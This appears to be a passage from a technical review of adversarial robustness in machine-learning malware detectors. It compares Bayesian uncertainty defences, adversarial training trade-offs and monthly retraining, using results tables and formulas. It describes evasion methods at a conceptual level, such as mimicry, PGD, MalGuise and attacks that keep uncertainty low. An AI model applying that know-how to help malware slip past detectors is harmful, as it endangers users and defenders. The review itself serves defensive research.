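| Bella, 5 particles | 1.84 million | 4.50 GB | 439 MB |
| Bella, 100 particles | 36.86 million | 5.19 GB | 572 MB |

Forty ordinary particles filled the graphics processor, while a hundred Bella particles took little more memory than a single network.

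Adversarial training would benefit less from Bella. The attack still needs a gradient from every particle, and each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, including the shared weights. Memory is also a smaller problem for a detector with 2,381 input features than for CLIP. Bella roughly matches full SVGD in accuracy on most of the image datasets, but the Bella paper names adversarial robustness as the exception. That may be because all its particles are small variations on one network, so an alteration that exploits a weakness in the shared weights can fool them all.

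## Can a model's uncertainty reveal adversarial malware without adversarial training?

The average score of a set of particles doesn't show how much they disagree. A file can average 0.5 because every particle is undecided, or because half are sure it is malicious and half are sure it is benign. In 2024, Doan and colleagues proposed treating such disagreement as a sign of adversarial malware, using particles trained only on unaltered files. They call this detection "for free" because it avoids both the computation of adversarial training and the loss of accuracy that such training often causes.

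They hypothesize that adversarial malware is likely to have an odd mixture of features that few training files share, because it has to keep working and the attacker tends to make only as many changes as it takes to cross the detector's boundary. Since the training data provide little information about the right score for such a file, particles that agree on ordinary files should disagree on it. This disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, which more training data of the right kind would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves, because no amount of data will determine the label if malicious and benign files share a feature vector.

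The idea of using a model's uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs came from image research. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) found that a network's uncertainty was distributed differently for adversarial images than for normal or noisy ones. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) also found that Bayesian networks were uncertain about adversarial images, and suggested using these networks as detectors. *OFEI* (2021) combined epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to detect altered Android malware.

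However, an attacker can keep adding benign content after the malware crosses the boundary. This can move it into a region where benign files are common, as in the mimicry attack that defeated PAD. The particles may then all classify the malware as benign.

### Measuring disagreement

Let $p_i$ be the malware probability from particle $i$, and $\bar p$ the average over $n$ particles. The entropy of a single probability is

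$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

It is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at $p=0.5$. (The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural.) The two measures of uncertainty are

$$\text{predictive entropy}=H(\bar p)\qquad\quad \text{mutual information}=H(\bar p)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i)$$

Predictive entropy measures the total uncertainty in the particles' average prediction, whatever its source. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the particles' individual predictions, leaving only the uncertainty that comes from differences between them. It equals how much one would expect to learn about which particles are right from seeing the file's true label.

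| Scores of ten particles | Average score | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five at 0.9, five at 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Ten at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two at 0.95, eight at 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ten at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |

The defence is meant for cases like the third row. The average score is benign, but two particles give the file high malware scores, and the mutual information is almost as high as for an even split. An attacker would want the result in the last row, where the verdict is benign and the particles all agree.

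Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, which depends only on the average score. If an attack pushes the average down to 0.01, the mutual information is at most 0.056. An attacker can therefore remove most of the disagreement just by making the malware look very benign.

### Results on Android, PDF and Windows files

Doan and colleagues trained their detectors on Drebin features from about 152,000 Android apps, some 15,000 of them malicious. Besides ten SVGD particles, they tried an ordinary ensemble of ten networks and two other Bayesian approximations: variational inference with ten draws of the weights, and dropout, which runs one network ten times with a random half of its internal units switched off each time.

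To produce real altered apps, they applied the code-transplanting attack of Pierazzi and colleagues to more than 4,600 malicious apps. They also attacked feature vectors with PGD. Both attacks have a budget that limits the total change to the vector, which for binary features is the number of features changed. For PDF files, they used a different gradient attack with its own budget.

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered malware sample has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen benign file. The table uses mutual information as the uncertainty measure, except for the single network, where it uses predictive entropy because one network has no disagreement to measure.

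| Attack | Budget | Single network | Dropout | Variational inference | Ensemble | SVGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real Android apps | 30 | 69.62% | 67.90% | 76.61% | 93.82% | 98.48% |
| Real Android apps | 60 | 50.16% | 64.32% | 73.61% | 87.71% | 97.33% |
| Real Android apps | 90 | 52.72% | 63.12% | 74.65% | 89.15% | 97.27% |
| PGD on Android features | 30 | 13.56% | 17.74% | 18.56% | 74.54% | 97.62% |
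| PGD on Android features | 60 | 12.34% | 14.81% | 16.95% | 66.01% | 97.73% |
| PGD on Android features | 90 | 12.23% | 15.85% | 16.75% | 54.34% | 97.85% |
| PDF files | 7 | 59.43% | 60.45% | 75.12% | 73.68% | 82.12% |
| PDF files | 8 | 65.32% | 67.46% | 76.01% | 76.23% | 92.64% |

SVGD did best throughout. Under PGD, dropout and variational inference did far worse than guessing. An AUC of 15.85% means that in about 84% of pairs, the detector was more certain about the altered malware than about the other file. So the hypothesis fails for two of the three Bayesian methods, and the ordinary ensemble beat both in every Android test.

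The uncertainty measure mattered much less than the training method. On real apps at a budget of 90, SVGD reached 96.82% with predictive entropy, less than half a percentage point below its result with mutual information.

Doan and colleagues attribute SVGD's success to the diversity of its particles, and they support this with a separate measurement. For each altered app, they computed how far each particle's prediction was from the average prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. SVGD had the highest values. But the average of these divergences over the particles is equal to the mutual information:

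$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)=H(\bar p)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i)$$

The measurement therefore repeats the finding that SVGD's particles disagree about altered malware. It doesn't explain why they disagree.

For Windows, the detectors were trained on EMBER and tested on the 1,001 altered files released by Erdemir and colleagues. The methods ranked much as they had on Android. Adv-MalBayes caught nearly all of these same files, which again had not been made to evade the detectors under test.

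### What the AUC leaves open

In several tests, the AUC rose as the attacker's budget grew. On PDF files, SVGD's AUC rose from 82.12% to 92.64% when the budget increased from 7 to 8. Under an older attack that adds features to Android malware, the single network's AUC rose from 68.75% with five changes to 75.95% with fifteen, and SVGD's rose from 97.41% to 99.23%.

A stronger attacker should not be easier to detect, so the rising AUC shows that the experiments did not find the worst case for the defender. The attacks probably optimize only for a low malware score and use up the changes they are allowed, and the extra changes make the file more unusual. An attacker who also tried to keep the model's uncertainty low could stop earlier or pick different changes.

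It is also unclear which model the attacks targeted. Doan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the detector. But for the real apps, they started from malware that "the base network" had detected and altered it beforehand, because the attack takes so much computing. They don't say that they repeated the attack against each defended model. If all the apps were made to fool the base network, the test measures how well the attack transfers to other models, and a model that differs more from the base network will look more robust.

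They report no attack success rates either. An altered app that SVGD still classifies as malicious counts towards the AUC in the same way as one that evades it. The AUC therefore doesn't measure what share of the apps that evaded SVGD had high uncertainty, which a defender would want to know.

They also did not measure detection at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and an AUC of 97.27% is compatible with almost any level of detection at that rate. A detector with that AUC might catch about 97% of the altered apps with no false alarms, or it might catch none until it has flagged 2.73% of the benign apps and then catch every altered app.

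### An earlier study with the opposite conclusion

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, had examined the same question using 24 Android detectors. They trained four neural networks with different features in six ways each, including dropout, variational inference and ensembles of ten. They trained all 24 on the Drebin dataset, which dates from before 2013.

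Uncertainty was useful when the test apps differed from the training apps only in their source. On apps from VirusShare, a malware repository, the accuracy of a network with Drebin features fell from 99.28% to 63.96%, but with variational inference it was 82.69%. When Li and colleagues discarded the verdicts with high entropy, most of the detectors became more accurate on the rest. The same filter was less reliable in a second test, where detectors trained on apps from 2014 classified apps from the next two years. Most of those detectors still reported low uncertainty for most apps even as they made more errors.

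For the adversarial test, they attacked a substitute network that used Drebin features, then rebuilt the altered feature vectors as 1,100 real apps per attack. One attack combined several versions of PGD with a method that moves malware towards regions where benign samples are common, and the other was a mimicry attack. The table shows the share of malware that two of the four networks still detected. DeepDrebin uses the same features as the substitute, while DeepDroid reads the sequence of instructions in an app's code.

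| Network | Training | No attack | Combined attack | Mimicry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepDrebin | Ordinary | 96.09% | 0% | 66.09% |
| DeepDrebin | Variational inference | 96.27% | 0% | 69.91% |
| DeepDrebin | Ensemble | 96.00% | 0% | 64.82% |
| DeepDroid | Ordinary | 91.55% | 85.45% | 86.09% |
| DeepDroid | Variational inference | 87.27% | 84.00% | 82.00% |
| DeepDroid | Ensemble | 92.55% | 90.64% | 89.55% |

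The zeros alone don't rule out using uncertainty to flag the altered apps, since a detector can be both wrong and uncertain. But for DeepDrebin's ensemble, the mean squared difference between the score and the correct answer was 1.000, the largest possible value. The ten networks' average score must therefore have been close to zero for practically every altered app, which can happen only if they all agree that the app is benign. That agreement leaves almost no entropy or mutual information.

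DeepDroid held up because the attack targeted features it doesn't use. In a talk about the paper, Li and colleagues suggested that uncertainty may be informative only if the underlying features are robust.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, dropout and variational inference failed under strong gradient attacks, and the ordinary ensemble was unreliable, though Doan and colleagues saw its AUC fall to about 54% rather than to zero. The choice of measure doesn't explain the difference, because Li and colleagues also used the averaged Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals mutual information. But they didn't test SVGD. The later study's positive conclusion depends heavily on this method, and nobody has tried it against the combined attack that got every altered app past the ensemble.

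### Attacks that aim at the uncertainty

A fair test of this defence needs an adaptive attack that tries to lower the malware score while keeping the uncertainty low. Researchers working on images and spam have developed several such attacks.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested the dropout-based detector from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. On handwritten digits, the detector caught 96% of the images from two simple attacks, with under 1% false alarms, and 75% of those from a stronger one. It still caught 60% of the images from a first adaptive attack, designed to evade it. A second adaptive attack, which accounted for the detector's random draws, evaded it 98% of the time, so testing only the first would have made the defence seem fairly good.

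Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, looked for inputs that a model misclassifies with at least 95% confidence and no more uncertainty than it had about the original. They found such inputs in every case they tried, although the confidence often fell just short of the target. They attacked a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model whose scores vary more smoothly than a neural network's. On the spam data, keeping the uncertainty low raised the average size of the change to the input only from 0.006 to 0.008. Bayesian neural networks, which the attack had not used, also misclassified many of these inputs confidently.

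Feng and colleagues, who found the faults in earlier tests of Bayesian robustness, also tested whether uncertainty can reveal adversarial images. They mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, discarded the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all discard rates. A perfect detector scores 87.5% on this measure, random discarding scores 50%, and a detector that discards all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

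| Images | Bayesian method | One-step attack (FGSM) | PGD against accuracy only | PGD against accuracy and uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Digits | Dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Clothing | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Clothing | Dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |

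The detectors look nearly perfect against a one-step attack, but under PGD most of them discard clean images before adversarial ones, even when the attack is not designed to reduce the uncertainty. The limit on mutual information makes this unsurprising, since predictions can't disagree much when their average is confident, even if it is wrong.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most exact way of sampling the posterior, performed better than dropout, which fits Doan and colleagues' view that better approximations give more useful uncertainty. Still, its best result against PGD was closer to random discarding than to perfect detection, and on pictures of clothing it did worse than random. Feng and colleagues also rechecked a 2018 experiment by Smith and Gal that had favoured epistemic uncertainty for detecting adversarial images. After they corrected errors in its code, detection was no better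 than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

More recent attacks can steer the uncertainty directly. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents a method that can move a model's entropy towards a chosen target, using only samples of the model's predictions and their gradients. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) includes an attack that raises uncertainty by maximising the entropy. Used on many harmless files, such an attack could overwhelm the people who check a malware detector's alarms. The paper's defence is to train the Bayesian network on attacked inputs, which is itself adversarial training.

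None of these adaptive attacks was aimed at malware or at SVGD particles. Attacks using malware could well be harder to adapt, because the attacker has to evade all ten particles while keeping the program working. But the history of such defences calls for caution. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. Doan and colleagues report no attack that targets the uncertainty. They claim only that uncertainty makes a detector harder to attack than a single network, not that it is a strong defence on its own. They add that their approximation of the posterior is still coarse.

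### Uncertainty at very low false-alarm rates

There is better evidence that uncertainty helps detect unaltered malware. In *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) studied Windows detectors at false-alarm rates down to 0.001%. They set each threshold using validation files and measured the result on separate test files. Most earlier studies had used the test files to set thresholds, which a company can't do with files it hasn't seen yet. In their experiments, setting thresholds that way distorted detection rates by more than 30% in some cases.

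They used the uncertainty to correct the score:

$$\hat y_{adj}=\hat y+\alpha_1 u_{epis}+\alpha_2 u_{alea}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the ensemble's average score, $u_{epis}$ is the mutual information and $u_{alea}$ is the average entropy of the individual networks. A search on the validation files finds the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ that give the highest detection rate at the desired false-alarm rate. If $\alpha_1$ is positive, disagreement among the networks makes a file more suspicious. The table shows detection rates on SOREL-20M for an ensemble of five networks that differ only in their random starting points.

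| Target false-alarm rate | Average score | With uncertainty correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 97.79% | 97.79% |
| 0.1% | 94.40% | 94.71% |
| 0.01% | 90.17% | 90.37% |
| 0.001% | 80.22% | 80.46% |

At the strictest setting, Nguyen and colleagues report that earlier methods detected about 69% of malware. Nearly all of the improvement to 80% came from averaging five networks, and the uncertainty correction added only about a quarter of a percentage point. The correction was more useful for decision trees at the target false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Without it, their actual rate was 0.149%. One version of the correction lowered this to 0.097% while detecting slightly more malware.

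A Bayesian version of MalConv and an ensemble of decision trees also tended to be more uncertain about malware from families absent from the training data than about malware from familiar families. The new families accounted for 363 of the 200,000 files in EMBER's test set. Bayesian logistic regression, a simpler model, mostly showed no such difference, perhaps because the predictions from its samples can't differ much.

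These results don't apply to attacks, because nobody had altered the files to evade the detectors. But they show that a convincing test would need many benign files. Nguyen and colleagues consider a false-alarm rate unreliable if it amounts to fewer than 100 false alarms in the test set. The Android dataset of Doan and colleagues has about 135,000 benign apps, so measuring a rate of 0.1% would require setting aside 100,000 of them for testing.

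### Is the defence free?

The method needs no adversarial examples of any kind, so it avoids the largest computation in this field. The extra particles multiply the computation for training and scoring, but the total is still far less than altering hundreds of thousands of programs takes. SVGD revealed attacks better than the ordinary ensemble but did slightly worse on unaltered apps, so a defender who wants to lose no accuracy on those apps would choose the ensemble.

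Handling files flagged as uncertain takes more resources than flagging them. If the system blocks them all, the benign ones add to the detector's existing false alarms. If it doesn't, it needs another way to decide what to do with them. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob, 2025) lists options including analyst review, a sandbox run, a scan with other tools and quarantine.

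Suppose a company scans ten million benign files and the alarm flags 1% of them. Running each of the 100,000 flagged files in a sandbox for 150 seconds would take 174 days of sandbox time. At 0.1%, it would take about 17 days. The false-alarm rate, which the 2024 experiments left out, therefore largely determines how much sandbox time the defence needs.

Yumlembam and colleagues tested how well uncertainty can flag unreliable verdicts when the files change without anyone targeting the detector. They trained on EMBER and tested on a dataset made up mainly of packed malware. Their system accepts a verdict only if the file's uncertainty isn't unusual compared with that of earlier files. The rate of wrongly accepted verdicts fell from 22.8% with an ordinary probability as the measure to 16% with the uncertainty of an ensemble. A method that needs less computation, because it estimates uncertainty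 with a single network, did worse than the ensemble under this kind of shift.

*Quantifiable Uncertainty* (Karbab, 2026) gives figures for analysts' workload. Its system, MAGMA, translates a Windows program back into readable code, looks up similar functions in a library of known files and has five copies of a language model classify the program. The copies' answers are partly random, so they can differ, and MAGMA uses the entropy of their votes to decide whether to send the file to an analyst.

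| Setting | False-alarm rate | Missed malware | Files sent to analysts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissive | 3.2% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Default | 1.6% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Strict | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.8% |

Five votes can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the operator has few settings. The default mainly sends 3–2 splits to an analyst, and the strict setting adds the 4–1 splits. If the default rate held for ten million files, analysts would receive 420,000. The five copies also take about 42 seconds per file on a workstation with six graphics processors, compared with 0.3 seconds for MalConv. Ten million files would take that workstation 13 years, so a system like this is practical only for the few files a faster detector has already selected.

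## What does robustness cost in accuracy, and does it last as malware changes?

Adversarial training changes a detector's scores for every file, including files nobody has altered. A hardened detector may therefore miss ordinary malware it used to catch, or flag benign programs it used to pass. Malware also keeps changing, so a company has to retrain its detector regularly, and each retraining can undo some of the hardening.

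### Where the lost detections come from

Suppose a detector flags any program that scores 0.5 or higher. Hardening raises the scores of altered malware, but also those of some benign programs that resemble it. If several benign installers now score 0.6, they cause false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would remove these false alarms, but the detector would then miss ordinary malware that scores 0.62. Hardening can therefore increase false alarms if the threshold stays fixed, or missed malware if the threshold rises to keep the false-alarm rate constant.

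*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which introduced the MalGuise attack, reports that one method of recognising altered files caught almost all of them but also flagged more than half of the benign files. That is an extreme case, and the losses from adversarial training are usually much smaller. When Lucas and colleagues trained MalConv on all three of their attacks, its detection rate fell from 96% to 91%, while the rate for their best GreedyBlock detector did not fall.

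### How large a loss is worth accepting?

Whether a loss of ordinary detections is acceptable depends on how much of the malware has been altered to evade the detector. A hypothetical detector catches 96% of ordinary malware and 20% of altered malware. After hardening, it catches 94% and 70% at the same false-alarm rate. The table shows how many of 10,000 malicious files each version catches.

| Share of malware that is altered | Before hardening | After hardening | Difference |
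| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,524 | 9,376 | −148 |
| 20% | 8,080 | 8,920 | +840 |

If hardening loses $c$ percentage points on ordinary malware and gains $g$ points on altered malware, the two versions catch equally many files when the altered share is

$$s=\frac{c}{c+g}$$

The break-even share here is 2/52, or 3.8%. If attackers switch to an alteration that was not in the training data and the gain shrinks to 5 points, it rises to 29%.

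A defender can't easily measure the share of malware that has been altered, because files that evade the detector raise no alarm. The share also depends on the detector, since attackers have more reason to alter their malware when doing so works. The formula counts all files equally, but an altered file may do more harm than an average one if someone made it for a particular victim.

### A thousand Android detectors

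Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained more than 1,000 Android detectors to find out what determines the gain and the loss. They varied several things:

- **Data:** one set of about 150,000 apps from 2016 to 2018, and another of about 323,000 from 2012 to 2018.
- **Features:** the 10,000 most distinctive Drebin features, of which each app has few, or the 379 features of a denser description called RAMDA.
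- **Classifier:** a linear support vector machine (SVM), a decision tree or a deep network.
- **Training settings:** the number of features the training attack may change, the share of malware it alters, and the attack itself.

Two of the training attacks, PGD and JSMA, change feature vectors even if no working app could have the result. The detector misclassifies JSMA's examples with less confidence than PGD's. The other two, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, respect the constraints on real apps. PK-Greedy is the code-transplanting attack of Pierazzi and colleagues and requires full knowledge of the detector, while EvadeDroid only queries it. Bostani and colleagues tested every detector with PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, starting from 1,000 malicious apps and allowing as many feature changes as in training.

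The next table gives F1 scores, the measure that McFadden and colleagues also used, on unaltered apps from the smaller dataset.

| Features and classifier | Ordinary training | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drebin, deep network | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Drebin, decision tree | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Drebin, linear SVM | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| RAMDA, deep network | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
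| RAMDA, decision tree | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| RAMDA, linear SVM | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |

The deep networks lost almost no accuracy, while the linear SVM lost up to 19.5 points. A linear classifier has a single flat boundary, so moving it to catch one altered app changes the classification of many others. A deep network can curve its boundary around the altered apps without reclassifying the rest.

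No classifier lost much accuracy when trained on PK-Greedy's realistic examples. Bostani and colleagues suggest that PGD and JSMA create malware examples with combinations of features that no real app can have, which makes malware and benign apps seem to overlap more than they do. But on Drebin features, the realistic examples also did little to make the linear SVM and the decision tree robust, so these two may have kept some of their accuracy only because the training changed them so little.

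F1 also doesn't show whether false alarms or missed malware increased. About 10% of the apps in the test were malicious. Malware is rarer than that for most users, so extra false alarms would lower F1 more in practice.

Training on realistic examples didn't always protect better than training on unrealistic ones. A deep network on Drebin features gained 63.6% robustness against PK-Greedy from training on that attack, but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. When trained on JSMA's unrealistic examples, it gained 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. This qualifies Dyrmishi and colleagues' earlier finding that unrealistic examples barely helped a Windows detector. On the denser RAMDA features, training on EvadeDroid protected the deep network against both attacks, apparently because EvadeDroid altered many of the features that both attacks use.

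Dyrmishi and colleagues had also found no benefit from using more unrealistic examples. In the Android experiments, altering a larger share of the malware usually made deep networks more robust. It also made linear SVMs more robust, but much less accurate. Raising the limit on changed features from 100 to as many as 800 brought little or no benefit.

PAD's designers argued for training on the strongest examples an attack can find. Bostani and colleagues dispute this because training with JSMA gave better robustness than training with PGD in 120 of 240 comparisons. Neither attack was better overall, though JSMA often did better for deep networks and PGD for linear SVMs on Drebin features.

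### Misleading ways to measure robustness

Studies often compare hardened detectors by robust accuracy alone, but a detector may score well because it was hard to evade from the start. Bostani and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the room there was for improvement:

$$R_{rel}=100\times\frac{R_h-R_v}{100-R_v}$$

where $R_v$ is the robust accuracy before hardening and $R_h$ the accuracy afterwards. A detector that goes from 10% to 55% and one that goes from 60% to 80% both score 50. This is a fair comparison of the training, but someone choosing a detector should still prefer the second, which misses less than half as much altered malware.

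They also warn against assuming that an attacker with full knowledge of the detector is the worst case. EvadeDroid often beat PK-Greedy against deep networks hardened with PGD, although it uses only the detector's outputs. The two attacks can make different changes to an app, and a better set of available changes may outweigh better information about the detector. Like Pierazzi and colleagues before them, they add that preserving the malware's behaviour isn't enough to make an attack realistic.

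Their fourth warning is less convincing. Because repeating every experiment would take too long, they recommend fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. This lets others reproduce a result but doesn't show whether another seed would have given the same one. One decision tree's robust accuracy against PK-Greedy was 58.1% when the training attack could change 50 features, 18.8% with 55 and 49.2% with 60. A defender who tried only one of these settings could badly misjudge how much adversarial training helps.

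### A detector updated every month

Bostani and colleagues mixed apps from all years in both the training and test sets, so their results don't cover malware that changes after training. Li and colleagues covered this in their study of monthly retraining. They trained a Windows detector on malware from March to May 2024, then updated it with 500 labelled files from one month and tested it on the next. They did this for five pairs of consecutive months, from July–August to November–December. Between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared in the previous month's data.

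Five hundred recent files give the detector little to learn from, so the method, AdvDA, also uses the older files. A second network is trained to distinguish old files from recent ones by the detector's internal features, while the detector learns features that make them hard to distinguish. Lessons from the many old files should then apply to the recent ones. The researchers hardened the detector by replacing recent files, or both old and recent ones, with altered versions.

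PGD changed the image that the detector makes of each file by up to 2 or 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. MalGuise altered the programs themselves. The table gives averages over the five windows. Its last column is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the detection rate on ordinary malware by the share of attacks that fail.

| Training attack | Files altered | Ordinary malware caught | PGD success (8 levels) | MalGuise success | Caught after MalGuise (estimate) |
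| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 70.3% | 100% | 12.9% | 61% |
| PGD, 2 levels | Recent | 68.4% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 58% |
| PGD, 2 levels | Old and recent | 66.6% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 57% |
| PGD, 8 levels | Recent | 58.8% | 79.5% | 14.1% | 51% |
| PGD, 8 levels | Old and recent | 57.5% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 52% |
| MalGuise | Recent | 70.0% | 100% | 5.1% | 66% |
| MalGuise | Old and recent | 31.3% | 100% | 3.2% | 30% |

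The detector that MalGuise fooled least often misses more than two thirds of malware before anyone alters it, so it would catch the least malware altered by MalGuise. Its resistance to MalGuise would not make up for the malware it misses, whatever share of files were altered. Altering only the recent malware hardly reduced detection and gave the best result in the last column.

For PGD, altering the old files as well was essential. When the detector trained on changes of up to 2 levels and faced attacks of the same size, altering them lowered the attack's success rate from 28.6% to 3.2%. But the same detector failed against 75.9% of attacks that could use 8 levels. According to Li and colleagues, protection against PGD learned on old files carries over to new ones because PGD makes similar changes to every picture, while MalGuise's changes depend on the individual program.

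Training against one attack did not reliably protect detectors against the other. Every PGD attack evaded the detectors trained against MalGuise. Detectors trained against PGD missed 10% to 15% of MalGuise attacks, which is not a clear change from 12.9% because the rates varied by about 7 to 14 percentage points between months.

Li and colleagues recommend choosing the defence according to the attack one expects. For a company that scans real files, MalGuise is more relevant than PGD, because PGD changes nearly every pixel of the image and hardly any program would still run after such a change to its bytes. The PGD results do show that the detector has weaknesses, and an attacker who knows its weights might find some that a working program can exploit. Nobody tested an attack here that used the weights and kept the program working, since MalGuise used only the detector's scores.

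The MalGuise rates are probably also too low. To compare all nine versions on the same files, the researchers attacked only malware that every version detected, which left between 54 and 541 files depending on the month and threshold. Because the weakest version detected so little malware, these were the easiest files to recognise. Other detectors benefit much less from the same kind of training. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, after adversarial training on MalGuise's examples, the attack still succeeded 50.68% of the time against MalConv, 55.33% against MalGraph and 83.10% against Magic.

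Even without an attack, the updated detector missed about 30% of the next month's malware, while MalGuise lowered detection by only about nine more percentage points. Some of the misses may come from the small amount of training data rather than from changes in malware. The experiment doesn't account for changes in benign software, because the benign files had no dates. The researchers used benign files from the older data to set thresholds for false-alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, so the actual rates could differ in later months.

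As a next step, Li and colleagues suggest running one detector hardened on PGD alongside another hardened on MalGuise, and flagging a file if either raises an alarm. An attacker would have to evade both. But two detectors with a false alarm rate of 0.1% each can together reach 0.2%, and lowering that rate means raising their thresholds and missing more malware.

### Errors that an update introduces

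An update can make a detector better on average and still miss files that the old version caught. Suppose the old and new versions each catch 9,500 of 10,000 malicious files, but the new one misses 300 that the old one caught and catches 300 that the old one missed. The detection rate is unchanged, but 300 known threats now evade detection, and anyone who kept those files can send them out again.

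*Regression aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* tested five ways of updating a detector incrementally, using four detectors and three datasets. Up to 3–6% of the malware that a detector had caught before an update got past it afterwards. The paper proposes adding a penalty for these misses to the training objective.

Hardening can cause the same problem. *Updating Windows Malware Detectors* (2024) found two kinds of error after adversarial training: malware flips, where the new version misses malware that the old one caught, and goodware flips, where it flags a benign file that the old one passed. The hardened model's advantage also didn't last. Without further updates, a detector retrained from scratch with adversarial examples did worse on files from 2022 to 2024 than the detector that had never been hardened.

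The paper's alternative is EXE-scanner, a separate model that works alongside the existing detector and looks for altered files. If it checks only files the detector has passed, it can't cause a malware flip, because every file the detector flagged stays flagged. It can still cause goodware flips, and an attacker who knows about it can try to evade both models.

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Demetrio, Oneto and colleagues, 2025) shows that an update meant to make a model more robust can let through attacks that the old version stopped. Average robustness can therefore rise even as some files become less well protected. To check for such regressions, a company has to keep its old attack files and run the new version on them, which takes little computing because the files already exist.

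### Paying for the hardening again

Researchers usually report the time it takes to harden a detector once. The table multiplies some of these times by twelve to estimate the yearly total if a company repeated the whole procedure every month. The times come from different hardware, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Training | One round | Twelve rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvDA, no hardening | 0.24 hours | 2.9 hours |
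| AdvDA, MalGuise on recent malware | 0.76 hours | 9.1 hours |
| AdvDA, MalGuise on old and recent malware | 18.4 hours | 9.2 days |
| Slowest Android detectors of Bostani and colleagues | 140 hours | 70 days |
| Best GreedyBlock detector | 10.8 days | 129 days |
| MalConv trained on all three attacks | 173 CPU-days | 5.7 CPU-years |

Bostani and colleagues report that producing one working Android example takes more than 200 seconds. Like McFadden and colleagues, they used precomputed feature changes instead of building every app, which reduced the time to about one second. Training a deep network on PK-Greedy could still take around 15 hours per epoch.

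Hardening a detector once and then retraining it on ordinary files saves this computation but gives up part of the protection. In McFadden and colleagues' Android experiment, doing so raised an attack's success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. Altering only the newest malware, as in the second row, looks like a better way to save computation, although the evidence comes from one detector and one attack over five months.

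A detector that works for longer could also need less retraining. Ponte and colleagues tested their 30 Windows detectors on files collected five years after the training data, in four-month windows, without changing the thresholds set at deployment. Detectors with hand-designed features performed well both over time and under attack, whereas most of the deep networks excelled only right after deployment. None of the detectors was adversarially trained, so the test can't show whether adversarial training makes detectors lose accuracy faster or more slowly. The results do suggest that choosing different features can provide some robustness and reduce the need for retraining.

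Retraining only when the detector starts to fail would save more, but the defender has to notice the failure. The detector's uncertainty is an unreliable sign of failure, as Li, Qiu and colleagues found on Android apps. Checking recent verdicts against correct labels is more dependable, but analysts or sandboxes have to supply those labels first.

Each new version of a detector also needs its own robustness test, because the old version's results no longer apply. For the Android detectors of Bostani and colleagues, testing took 780 seconds per model. Testing one raw-byte detector with the attacks of Lucas and colleagues takes about 17 CPU-days on average. At that rate, testing twelve monthly versions would take more than half a CPU-year.
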